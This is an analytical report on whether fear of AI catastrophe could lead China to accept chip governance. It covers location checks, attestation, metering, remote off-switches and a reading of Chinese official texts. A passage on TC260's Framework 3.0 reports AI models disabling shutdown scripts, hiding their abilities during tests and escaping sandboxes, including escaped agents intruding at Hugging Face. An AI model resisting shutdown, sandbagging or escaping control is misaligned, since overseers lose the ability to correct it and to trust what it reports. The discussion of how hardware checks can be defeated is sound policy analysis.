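# Shared catastrophic-risk reduction as a motive for Chinese acceptance of AI chip governance

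## What chip governance would ask of China, and how a motive can be tested

AI chip governance means the rules and technical features that let a government or other outside party check or limit the use of AI chips. It differs from export controls, which limit who may buy the chips. Most of the designs come from researchers in the United States and Britain, who had chips from US companies such as Nvidia in mind. But China runs a large stock of AI chips and makes its own, chiefly Huawei's Ascend series, and a scheme that left those chips out would have a very large gap. Beijing might agree to include them in exchange for something such as access to better chips, or because its leaders feared an AI catastrophe and thought the checks would make one less likely. Whether that fear alone could be enough depends on what China would have to accept and what its leaders would have to believe.

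### AI chips and why developers need so many

An AI chip is a processor built for training AI models (adjusting their internal parameters using very large amounts of data) or for running them afterwards. Training consists mostly of arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, the most of any training run of publicly known size. It finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Nvidia's H100, the chip usually used for comparison, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that peak, one H100 would need about 40,000 years to complete a run of Grok 4's size, and 100,000 H100s would need a little under five months.

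The chips in a training run also have to exchange results constantly over fast links, so operators pack them together in large buildings that use a lot of power. This is why governance proposals focus on hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone can copy data and algorithms. A chip, however, is a physical object that one party has and another lacks.

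### Four features and how far along they are

Four features recur in the proposals. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates them on a scale of "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" and "speculative", and rates none of the four "currently deployable" in a form that a treaty could rely on.

Location verification is the furthest along. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a challenge over the internet, the chip signs it with a private key that no other chip holds, and the server checks the signature and times the reply. Because signals can't travel faster than light, a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server, and in practice nearer, since signals in cables are slower and take detours. Using several servers narrows the region. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reported that Nvidia has been building an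 optional tool that estimates location in much this way. Bill Foster, a US congressman who co-sponsors a bill to require location checks, recalls Nvidia's representatives telling him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's industry association had called the requirement potentially infeasible. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the system is feasible at a "non-trivial cost" and would produce leads on smugglers, but has serious shortcomings. One is that the scheme depends on the key staying secret. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* warns that an adversary with physical access to the chip might extract the key. A location check also doesn't show what the chip is doing.

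Attestation addresses that question. The manufacturer fixes a secret key in the chip at the factory. When the machine starts, the hardware takes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with the key. A distant party then verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of approved software. Nvidia already sells this to customers who want to keep their data from the owner of the data centre. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports tests of the protected mode, which includes attestation, across eight chips in a single machine. The mode reduced speed by about 1–3% when running models and 10–13% when training them. This answers an older objection that the technique worked only on single chips. But the two researchers, who work for a vendor, assumed the mode was secure and measured only the loss of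 speed, and a leading training run spans thousands of such machines. Ansari still lists attestation under "requires R&D" for use against a determined state.

In metering, a counter on each chip tallies its operations, a secure part of the chip signs the tally, and a verifier adds up the tallies from a whole cluster. The verifier then compares the total with what the developer declared, or with a legal threshold such as the 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act. The total is of little use if it leaves out some of the chips. H100s already contain counters, but Nvidia put them there for debugging, and anyone who controls the firmware can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop a hardened version, and that it would take another four years for enough of the chips in service to have it.

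Expiring licences go beyond checking how a chip is used, because they can also stop it from working. The chip holds an allowance that shrinks as it computes. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows drastically or stops until an authority issues a new signed licence. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design with thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip, each able to halt the logic around it, so an attacker would have to defeat a great many of them. The licence could require signatures from several independent parties. This matters for China because a switch controlled by Washington alone would be hard to distinguish from a backdoor. Beijing has objected to less intrusive measures. In 2025 it summoned Nvidia over location tracking and other alleged risks in its H20 chip, The Spokesman-Review reported. Ansari rates the engineering as "requires R&D"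 and the politics of remote shutdown as "speculative".

All four are difficult to secure against whoever holds the chip. Firms design commercial security features against thieves and snooping neighbours, and CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) noted that such features would need much hardening to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. A government that hosts the chips and wants to cheat is such an attacker. Ansari replies that chips should be required to show evidence of tampering, as in nuclear inspections, rather than be impossible to tamper with. This seems right for a treaty between states, but it requires on-site inspections.

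### Three levels of acceptance

China could accept chip governance in part. We distinguish three levels of acceptance because a motive strong enough for one may be far too weak for the next.

The least demanding request is that China tolerate features on imported chips. Chinese companies would keep buying and running Nvidia's products with location checks or attestation switched on, and the government would not forbid it. Nobody in China would have to build anything, and Beijing could quickly reverse its decision. But this arrangement would not cover domestic chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a profile of a data centre in Inner Mongolia, estimates that the site runs the equivalent of 81,000 H100s entirely on Ascend chips and will reach about 141,000 by early 2028. Epoch AI puts the site's present capacity at only 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.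 Yet Ascend chips were reportedly used for some of the training of DeepSeek's V4 model, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* notes that Huawei did not specify which stage. Governing only imports would also give Chinese developers one more reason to move to Huawei.

Checks on declared data centres would require a good deal more of China, which would have to list its large AI facilities and let outsiders verify what happens inside them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe a full version with continuing physical access for inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared workloads to see whether the results match. Much of this works from outside the chip, so it could in principle cover Ascend chips without modifying them. Inspectors could start soon because visits need no new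 technology. Confirming that a data centre's computations follow agreed rules is harder. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge such rules unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort, including installing special-purpose verification hardware in the data centres and building a jointly verified site for confidential computations.

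The weak point at this level is the chips and facilities China does not declare. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million leading AI chips to particular companies and can attribute another 1.12 million only to China. Satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A foreign government that suspected a hidden reserve would want intelligence and surprise inspections in addition to access to declared sites, and these are the measures a secretive state likes least.

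The most demanding level is building governance features into Chinese-made chips. Huawei would have to redesign the Ascend series, and foreign verifiers would need some way to confirm that the finished chips match the design and that every chip leaving the factory is recorded. Attestation depends on trust in the manufacturer, so Washington would have to trust Huawei's signing keys, just as Beijing now has to trust Nvidia's, unless both sides could inspect how the keys get into the chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that the full features would mostly reach new chips, while older ones would stay in use for years with few guarantees or none. Even if the Chinese government wanted this level immediately, it would have to rely on inspections in the meantime.

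### Three kinds of catastrophe

"Catastrophic AI risk" here means the chance that AI causes mass death or comparable damage. The term covers three different fears, and a Chinese official can hold one without the others.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop. O'Gara and colleagues write that this could happen either because people hand over more and more decisions to AI under competitive pressure or because a developer accidentally creates a system that seeks power for itself.

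Misuse by non-state actors means terrorists, criminals or other groups using AI, for example, to build biological weapons or mount larger cyberattacks than they otherwise could.

"War or nuclear escalation" covers military uses of AI that make armed conflict more likely or harder to stop, including any that affect the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

Of these three, chip governance is best suited to loss of control, at least as long as the most capable systems come from enormous training runs in buildings that inspectors can find. It is less suited to misuse, because a criminal group does not need 100,000 chips if it can download an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run) and use it on a handful. Checks on large data centres would therefore help against misuse mainly by governing which models developers train and release. Chip governance is poorly suited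 to war. Harack and colleagues expect rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain only partly verifiable even after five years of effort. Counting chips would also do little to confirm a promise about who decides on a nuclear launch, because that promise concerns command procedures.

The fears also differ in who poses the threat. A terrorist with a dangerous model threatens both Beijing and Washington, while in a war each government fears the other. Loss of control falls between these two cases, because an American laboratory's failure could harm China, and Chinese law does not cover that laboratory. Beijing therefore has a reason to want checks on American chips, but it would have a reason to accept checks on its own chips only if it could not get the American checks otherwise.

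### What would have to be true

Risk reduction is a sufficient motive if China would accept one of the three levels for its sake alone, with no lifting of export controls, no chips and no other concession thrown in. For that, four things have to hold together:

1. China's leaders believe the danger is serious.
2. They think domestic rules alone cannot meet it.
3. They think chips are the right point of control.
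4. They judge that the gain in safety exceeds the cost of acceptance.

If each of the four conditions had a 70% chance of holding, independently of the rest, the whole chain would hold only about 24% of the time. This figure is only an illustration, because the conditions are probably not independent (a leader who is truly frightened will accept greater sacrifices). But it helps explain why proof that Chinese leaders worry about AI settles so little, even though most of the argument on this subject is about whether they do.

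A government's behavior would also differ depending on where its reasoning stopped short of accepting chip governance. A government that takes the danger seriously but trusts its own rules will license models, censor outputs and drill for emergencies, and show no interest in verification abroad. One that wants international rules but doubts that they should apply to chips will propose commitments about models, data or military use. One that accepts the case for chip checks but finds the terms too demanding will negotiate over who holds the keys and who inspects whom, and only this behavior would suggest that a deal was close.

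Each kind of evidence bears on only some of these conditions. Speeches and official documents help show whether leaders believe in the danger and, when they propose remedies, whether leaders think domestic rules are enough. Chinese experts and safety institutes can show that the arguments are circulating, though experts do not make the decisions. Negotiations are better evidence of whether leaders see a need for foreign cooperation, because a government has to accept or reject a specific text. Beijing's treatment of open-weight models and foreign chip features helps show how it views chips as a point of control and how much it values autonomy. Earlier arms control agreements show what China has given up to be safer from other technologies. Formal reasoning can identify when acceptance would be rational, but it cannot establish that anyone in Beijing sees it that way.

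### Who speaks for China

The weight of a Chinese statement depends heavily on who made it. Only Xi Jinping and the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group that runs the Communist Party, could commit the country to foreign checks on its data centres. Their statements about AI tend to be brief and general, so their silence on a technical matter like chip metering is weak evidence either way.

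Ministries and regulators have different responsibilities. The Foreign Ministry states China's position abroad but does not run the chip industry. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the National Development and Reform Commission steer that industry, and the Cyberspace Administration regulates AI services. A diplomat's supportive statement may therefore be weak evidence of the views of the officials who would have to open facilities to inspection.

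Below them, standards bodies such as TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, write technical guidance that is mostly voluntary, although regulators borrow from it. State think tanks, some of them attached to ministries or the security services, can float ideas that the government may later adopt or disown. University academics can speak most freely, but they have the least power to commit anyone. A few advise the leadership, so when a professor warns about loss of control, the authorities at least tolerate the warning and may have heard it. The warning is much stronger evidence once the same wording appears in a decision of the Party's Central Committee.

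## What Chinese leaders and official documents say about AI catastrophe

Since at least 2023, Chinese officials have raised the concern that AI could escape human control, and Xi Jinping did so himself in July 2026. The value of these statements as evidence of a motive for accepting chip governance depends on each text's audience, how much of the text covers this risk, and whether the proposed remedies come close to governing chips. Four of the main texts are statements by Xi or products of Chinese diplomacy. The longest and most technical, the AI Safety Governance Framework, comes from the standards committee TC260.

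### The 2023 Initiative and the Politburo session of 2025

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) is a short list of principles that Xi proposed to other governments in October 2023. The ministry asks countries to fight the misuse of AI by "terrorists, extreme forces, and transnational organized criminal groups". It also asks developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", in a sentence that also covers explainability and data quality. It proposes some measures that could help with verification, including testing according to risk level, AI that people can review, monitor and trace, and UN discussions on an international institution. But it doesn't specify who would do the reviewing, and it mentions the UN institution in a paragraph on giving developing countries a larger voice. The ministry addresses hardware only in a complaint about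 US export controls, where it objects to "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain.

In April 2025, Xi spoke about AI to a domestic audience at a study session of the Politburo, the two dozen officials at the top of the Communist Party. At these sessions, an outside expert lectures and Xi then gives his views. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) reports that Xi said AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" along with unprecedented opportunities, and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, called this official summary one of "precious few utterances" on AI to come directly from Xi.

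That passage fills one of the six paragraphs on Xi's speech. The others deal with research, industry, policy support and foreign cooperation. In one of these, Xi urges a concentrated effort on high-end chips and an "autonomously controllable" system of AI hardware and software. An editor's note in *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, a forum published by Stanford's DigiChina project on Chinese technology policy, explains that "controllable" here means free of foreign interference. Three paragraphs later, the same Chinese word (可控) describes AI that is safe and reliable. So anyone who counts every mention of control by Chinese leaders as a worry about safety will include some calls for chip independence.

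Specialists disagreed about how much had changed. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that follows AI safety in China, wrote in the DigiChina forum that the leadership had never before called AI's risks "unprecedented". They added that such summaries usually give safety a sentence or two, while this one gave it a whole paragraph. But Xi did not name a specific technology or scenario. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how closely the message resembled earlier ones despite everything that had happened in AI. The summary does not mention language models or artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work). Toner saw the choice of lecturer, the computer-vision researcher Zheng Nanning, as a further sign that the Politburo was not especially interested in such developments.

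That last sign has since weakened. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) reports that Zheng warned in a July 2025 speech that once AI is in charge of its own training it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Outsiders don't know whether Zheng told the Politburo this in April, but the leaders had listened to someone who took the idea seriously by July at the latest.

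### The Action Plan and computing power

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs came out at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July. Its preamble names six principles: AI for good, respect for national sovereignty, alignment with development goals, safety and controllability, fairness and inclusiveness, and open cooperation. Safety is also the tenth of the plan's 13 actions. The first nine cover seizing AI's opportunities, innovation, the spread of AI through industry, infrastructure, open source, data, energy, technical standards and government use of AI. The last three cover the UN's Global Digital Compact, help for developing countries, and the involvement of companies and researchers.

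The safety action is the longest of the 13, though it makes up only about a tenth of the plan. It calls on governments to assess risks promptly, sort AI into tiers, build a system for testing it, share information about threats and prepare for emergencies. It also calls for more research on making AI interpretable and for ways to trace AI services to prevent misuse. As part of its help for developing countries, the plan proposes platforms on which countries would recognise each other's safety assessments. This is the closest the plan comes to verification across borders, because one government would have to trust tests done in another country. The plan does not provide for inspections. It also does not mention terrorists, weapons or loss of control, so it is vaguer about the worst dangers than the 2023 Initiative.

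The plan strongly supports open-source AI, calling for cross-border developer communities, shared technical documentation and lower barriers to using AI. It attaches two conditions: open-source communities should follow technical safety guidelines, and only "non-sensitive" resources should flow freely. The plan does not define which resources are sensitive, so it is unclear whether developers could still release a very capable model for anyone to download.

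The plan treats computing power as something to build and share. Its action on infrastructure calls for faster construction of "intelligent computing power, data centers and other infrastructure" around the world, and for helping poorer countries use it. The plan also calls for a "unified computing power standard system". In principle, such a standard could one day include attestation, by which a chip proves what software it has loaded, but the plan mentions the standard alongside interoperability, so the aim seems to be making equipment work together. The word "chips" appears only once, in the action on energy, which recommends low-power ones. The tracing the plan proposes applies to AI services, not hardware.

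The document supports building more computing power, but no provision restricts, counts or verifies it. It could have included checks on how people use that power, just as nuclear treaties combine access to reactors with inspections. The document also commits Beijing to little. Concordia AI points out that it was issued in the conference's name, not directly by the central government, and that it names no body to carry it out.

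### Xi's call to forestall loss of control

Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026 that people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that this is Xi's first known mention of loss of control specifically about AI. In January, at a Politburo study session on developing new industries, Xi had mentioned it in relation to future technologies in general (CSIS, *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, 2026).

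Safety was also more prominent in the July speech than in earlier ones. Xi devotes the second of his four "observations" to it, asking for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group notes in the same DigiChina forum that leaders used to leave the topic to the end of their remarks or mention it only perfunctorily. But by a generous count, only about 200 of the roughly 1,300 words in the English version concern safety or risk, and loss of control is mentioned in a single clause near the end. Most of the rest is about growth, open source, cultural diversity, developing countries and a new Chinese-backed body in Shanghai, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

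What Xi meant by the phrase is uncertain. Arcesati doubts that China's leaders share the international AI safety community's worry that a highly capable system might pursue goals its makers never intended. "Control" in Chinese policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the Party's main theoretical journal, published the day before the speech, leaned towards a broad meaning that includes preserving human judgement and power. Arcesati sees one hint of the narrower worry, however, in Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary" risks.

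The distinction matches categories in the Safety Framework, which strengthens that hint. TC260 lists models that deceive their evaluators under inherent risks, and complete loss of human control over AI under secondary risks. Xi's speechwriters very probably knew this. But the secondary category also covers AI's effects on society, culture and the environment, so Xi may have had those in mind as much as rogue AI.

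Chinese regulators often use "loss of control" to mean something more ordinary than a catastrophe. Their May 2026 guidelines on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) list "operational loss of control" beside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The regulators want developers to be able to detect, block and reverse an agent's improper actions, and users to keep the final decision. An agent that deletes the wrong files is out of control in this sense. Permissions and monitoring software handle that problem well enough without data-centre inspections. The case for chip governance rests on the larger fear of a system so capable that no operator could stop it.

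Right after the passage on human control, Xi asked countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI. The US government has justified its chip controls on national security grounds, and Chinese officials could raise the same objection to US-designed chip checks. Xi also promised continued openness. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China concluded that Beijing was not ready to give up open-source AI despite its risks, because foreign dependence on Chinese models is too valuable an opportunity.

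### The Safety Framework, from version 1.0 to version 3.0

The most explicit official language on catastrophe comes from the engineers and lawyers of TC260, who write the *AI Safety Governance Framework* under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration and have published a version every September since 2024. TC260 presents *Version 1.0* (2024) as a way to put Xi's 2023 Initiative into practice. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) explains that the Framework divides risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise from its use. One of these risks resembles the scenarios that Californian safety institutes describe. As The Straits Times summarises it, TC260 could not rule out that future AI might acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

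Version 2.0 appeared on 15 September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) notes that TC260 kept the structure and added a system for grading risks. TC260 also sharpened the loss-of-control scenario, in which AI might now make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence before it begins to gather resources and power. It added preventing loss of control as a governance principle. In a commentary on the regulator's website, reported by China Daily (2025), Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote that the Framework is meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. The Party has been concerned with the first two for much longer than the third.

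The same version discussed weapons at length. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan and Singer (2025) call its passage on nuclear, biological, chemical and missile knowledge perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training gives AI models dangerous knowledge. TC260 warned that "extremist groups and terrorists may be able to acquire relevant knowledge" through AI that looks up documents, and proposed keeping sensitive material out of the training data. To guard against loss of control, it proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. It also warned that open-weight models make it easier for criminals to train malicious versions, but offered little beyond better assessment of how flaws spread. Developers and operators would apply these measures to data, models and running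 systems, and none of the measures involves chips.

Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) announced TC260's bilingual *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026. The framework's preface goes further than earlier official texts on AI that improves itself. It says AI already shows signs of speeding up its own progress, as models learn, optimise and improve themselves recursively, and it calls for vigilance about whether the technology's pace and direction will exceed what people can foresee and control. The statement of principles proposes research on consensus guidelines for "catastrophic risk" (灾难性风险), a term that does not appear in Xi's two statements, the Initiative or the Action Plan.

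Version 3.0 also treats loss of control as something that has begun to happen, whereas version 1.0 placed it in the future. A box describes models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, models that hid their abilities when they noticed a test, and models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to get a better score. TC260 names no developer, but the last case resembles the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, by escaped OpenAI agents. The Straits Times also reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got around a British government sandbox in August. Concrete incidents are more likely to move regulators than thought experiments, and their use here suggests that at least this part of the bureaucracy follows the evidence closely.

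By "consensus", however, TC260 means countries aligning their development strategies, rules and technical standards, with the new Shanghai organisation in a leading role, rather than a US-China agreement with inspections. This process could produce sensible guidelines on catastrophic risk that include no way of checking whether anyone followed them.

Version 3.0 lists two risks involving chips. Flaws and backdoors in chips could let attackers tamper with a model, steal its parameters or hijack a training run. And "certain countries" could use technological monopoly and export controls to cut off the supply of chips, software and tools. China's main official catalogue of AI safety risks therefore counts foreign chip restrictions as a hazard. Attestation is a defence against hijacked training, so TC260 could recommend it for Chinese data centres on security grounds alone, provided that Chinese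 institutions held the keys. This would put some of the hardware needed for chip governance in place, but it would not amount to acceptance, since no outsider could check anything.

None of the three versions is binding. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes version 1.0 as a "toolbox" that prepared the ground for later rules. Chinese law scholar Wen Yuheng says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 3.0 is "not mandatory" but a benchmark that regulators may follow. Regulators have followed earlier versions. Sheehan and Singer report that TC260 drafted a list of the technical standards needed for version 1.0 within four months, and that standards for labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. TC260 also asked for help with a formal standard on grading risks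 ten days after releasing version 2.0. But the resulting obligations fall mostly on companies. AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, classifies the first version as applying primarily to the private sector. China can regulate its own companies without conceding anything to other states.

### What competes with catastrophe for attention

Version 3.0 proposes guidelines on catastrophic risk in the same sentence that names promoting AI innovation and development as the first priority. In the English half, only three of the about 19 pages classifying risks cover secondary risks, which include AI escaping human control. This somewhat understates the concern, since deception and sandbox escapes are listed under inherent risks. A separate appendix on AI agents takes 14 pages, and the committee's practical interest now seems to lie there.

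Officials who explained version 3.0 to the public said little about catastrophe. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report republished by the state radio broadcaster, Wang Zhiwei of a centre under the Cyberspace Administration discusses contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the protection of personal information. Li Yangchun of a state research institute describes a real verification scheme with the Chinese state at the top, in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. The report also includes the remark that no party can easily cope with AI's risks alone, which bears on whether officials think domestic rules are enough, but the examples that follow are about industry bodies sharing case studies and incident notices.

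The Party is much more concerned with politically sensitive content than with AI catastrophe. Sheehan and Singer call control over such content the core driver of China's binding AI rules so far, and they do not expect that to change, although version 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks. The Politburo devoted its November 2025 study session to managing online content. CSET concludes in an introduction to the translation of Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025) that Xi appears to see AI more as an aid to the Party's control of the internet than as a threat to it. Leaders who see AI as a useful tool for governing will probably be slower to see it as something they cannot control.

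Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it thought the event unlikely in the near term. It also reports that China's 2025 white paper on arms control mentions AI in connection with dual-use chemicals but not with biological or nuclear weapons. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes the prevailing view in Beijing as being that AI is "a powerful but governable technology". If leaders hold that view, they can sincerely worry about loss of control and still expect Chinese regulators to handle it.

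Some of their fear is also of the United States rather than of AI itself. On 13 September 2026, the day before version 3.0 came out, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. The Straits Times reported his warning, and also reported that the Party newspaper Global Times had dismissed Anthropic's call to slow AI development as a "Cold War" tactic. Fear of American models could in theory lead Beijing to seek mutual limits, but it is at least as good a reason to build stronger models and more chips at home, the course Xi had set at the Politburo in 2025.

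### The optimistic reading and its selection of passages

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a three-page memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the best-known case for taking these statements at face value. MIRI is a Californian organisation that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The memo collects statements from Chinese officials and experts as evidence of a "desire to coordinate on the problem of AI". Besides Xi's 2026 speech and the Initiative, it cites Xi's 2024 agreement with Joe Biden that humans should control nuclear weapons. It also cites Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's warning at Davos in 2025 that reckless competition among countries would bring a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. Another statement it includes is from China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, who told the Security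 Council in 2023 that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

The quotations are genuine, and together they refute the claim that Chinese officials never talk about losing control of AI. But MIRI chose them to make a case, and this shows in what it left out. In the quotation from the end of Xi's speech, an ellipsis replaces a call to develop AI "for the positive, for good and for humanity", so that loss of control appears to be the one thing Xi demanded. MIRI quotes Xi's passage on human control at length but stops just before the sentence against overstretching national security. It quotes the Initiative's support for an international institution but cuts the surrounding words about a greater voice and equal rights for developing countries, and it omits the objection to "unilateral coercive measures". None of these cuts reverses the meaning of a quotation,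 but they remove the parts that would matter most to someone negotiating over chips.

The strongest language also comes from the speakers with the least authority. Of the memo's twelve entries, seven cite the government or a declaration it signed, and five cite scholars or CnAISDA, the network that presents itself as China's AI safety institute. All mentions of human extinction or "existential" risk are in those five. The officials speak of wild horses, Pandora's box and human control. Diplomats everywhere use milder words than professors, so the officials may be more worried than they sound, but their words can't be used as proof of that. None of this undermines MIRI's opening claim that China has signalled a willingness to engage on global AI governance. A willingness to let foreigners check Chinese chips is a much larger claim, and none of the twelve entries mentions chips or computing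 power.

A broader objection, which has some merit, is that all such language serves diplomacy. Lu observes in DigiChina's forum that Chinese leaders treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while China's models lagged, and said more about it as the models approached the frontier. At that stage, in Lu's account, a country that wants to lead needs to share international worries. Lu leaves open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic". Xi's speech and the Action Plan had a foreign audience, much of it in developing countries that China hopes to win over, and China gives up little by talking to them about responsible AI.

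The objection is weaker against the Framework. Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 was mainly for domestic use rather than diplomacy. TC260 published an English translation, but it released the document during China's own cybersecurity week, not at the UN General Assembly the following week, where Beijing presented a different initiative. The earlier version had also led to standards. A government that merely wanted to impress foreigners would have little reason to put circuit breakers into guidance for its own companies. The Politburo summary was also mainly a signal to Chinese officials. The domestic texts are therefore the best evidence that the worry is sincere, but they also present chips as something China must make for itself and protect.

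### What official texts can show about belief

A government's statement is evidence of what it believes only if the government would have been less likely to make the statement without believing it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer sees a 50% chance that China's leaders seriously fear an AI catastrophe. Leaders who did would have a 95% chance of calling in a speech for AI to remain under human control, but leaders who only wanted to look responsible would have an 80% chance of doing the same. Hearing the speech should then raise the observer's estimate only to about 54%. Detailed domestic guidance on stopping runaway systems is harder to explain without real concern. If leaders who feared a catastrophe had a 60% chance of issuing it and other leaders had a 30% chance, the guidance would raise the estimate from 50% to 67%. A technical annex can therefore be better evidence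 of concern than a president's speech.

The wording has also passed between levels of the Chinese state. TC260 adopted the prevention of loss of control as a principle in 2025, and Xi used the phrase ten months later. Two months after that, TC260 added Xi's formula on laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to the corresponding principle in version 3.0. The preface to that version also takes up the "questions posed by our times" from his speech, one of which is how to get along with thinking machines. It is therefore very likely that the idea has reached the top leadership and that officials can now work on it without political risk. This does not show how worried Xi is, because speechwriters borrow from committees and Party officials repeat a leader's phrases whatever the leader privately thinks.

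Neither the Initiative nor the Action Plan contains a demand for international inspection of American data centres, and Xi did not make one in 2025 or 2026. Official silence on technical matters is usually weak evidence, but this omission is more significant than most. If China's leaders feared that an American laboratory might lose control of its AI, and saw chips as the way to prevent it, their diplomats could demand inspections with almost no effort and put Washington in an awkward position. Perhaps China's leaders do not see chips as a way to control AI, or perhaps they do and expect that the Americans would ask for the same access in return.

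## What Chinese safety institutes do and what experts believe

Some Chinese scientists worried about losing control of AI years before Xi mentioned it. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the concern to a small group of technical experts in the late 2010s. In 2021, an advisory body to the Ministry of Science and Technology, chaired by Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, published ethical norms asking that AI always be under human control. Nearly the same phrase later appeared in the 2023 Initiative and in Xi's 2026 speech. Experts can evidently supply the Chinese state with language, but whether they could also lead it to accept checks on chips depends on what they ask for and who listens to them.

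### CnAISDA, a network without staff of its own

In February 2025 several of these experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. They presented it as China's version of the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had announced in 2023. The British institute tests models for dangerous abilities and began with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA does no testing, and Singer and colleagues found no sign of a separate staff, research team or budget. Its website was only in English. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, which draws on the same research, described much the same situation in October 2025.

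CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions, and its Chinese name means "network". Tsinghua University provides its address and phone number. Other members include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Lab, and CAICT, a research academy under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The member that most surprised Singer and colleagues was CCID, an industrial development centre under the same ministry. CCID coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association. Singer and colleagues suspect it is there to provide administrative support or to represent industry. It links the network to China's chipmakers, but it has played only a small part in international AI policy.

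CnAISDA's leading figures carry more weight than the organisation itself. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, is its main public advocate. Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and has received a public letter of praise from Xi. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu says CnAISDA was set up "with government support", and AI Frontiers reports that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, one of the two bodies that steer the chip industry, has confirmed this. CnAISDA has no publicly announced power to commit the government or give orders to developers. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly to have a seat in international discussions. Its name also puts safety before development in English but reverses the order in Chinese.

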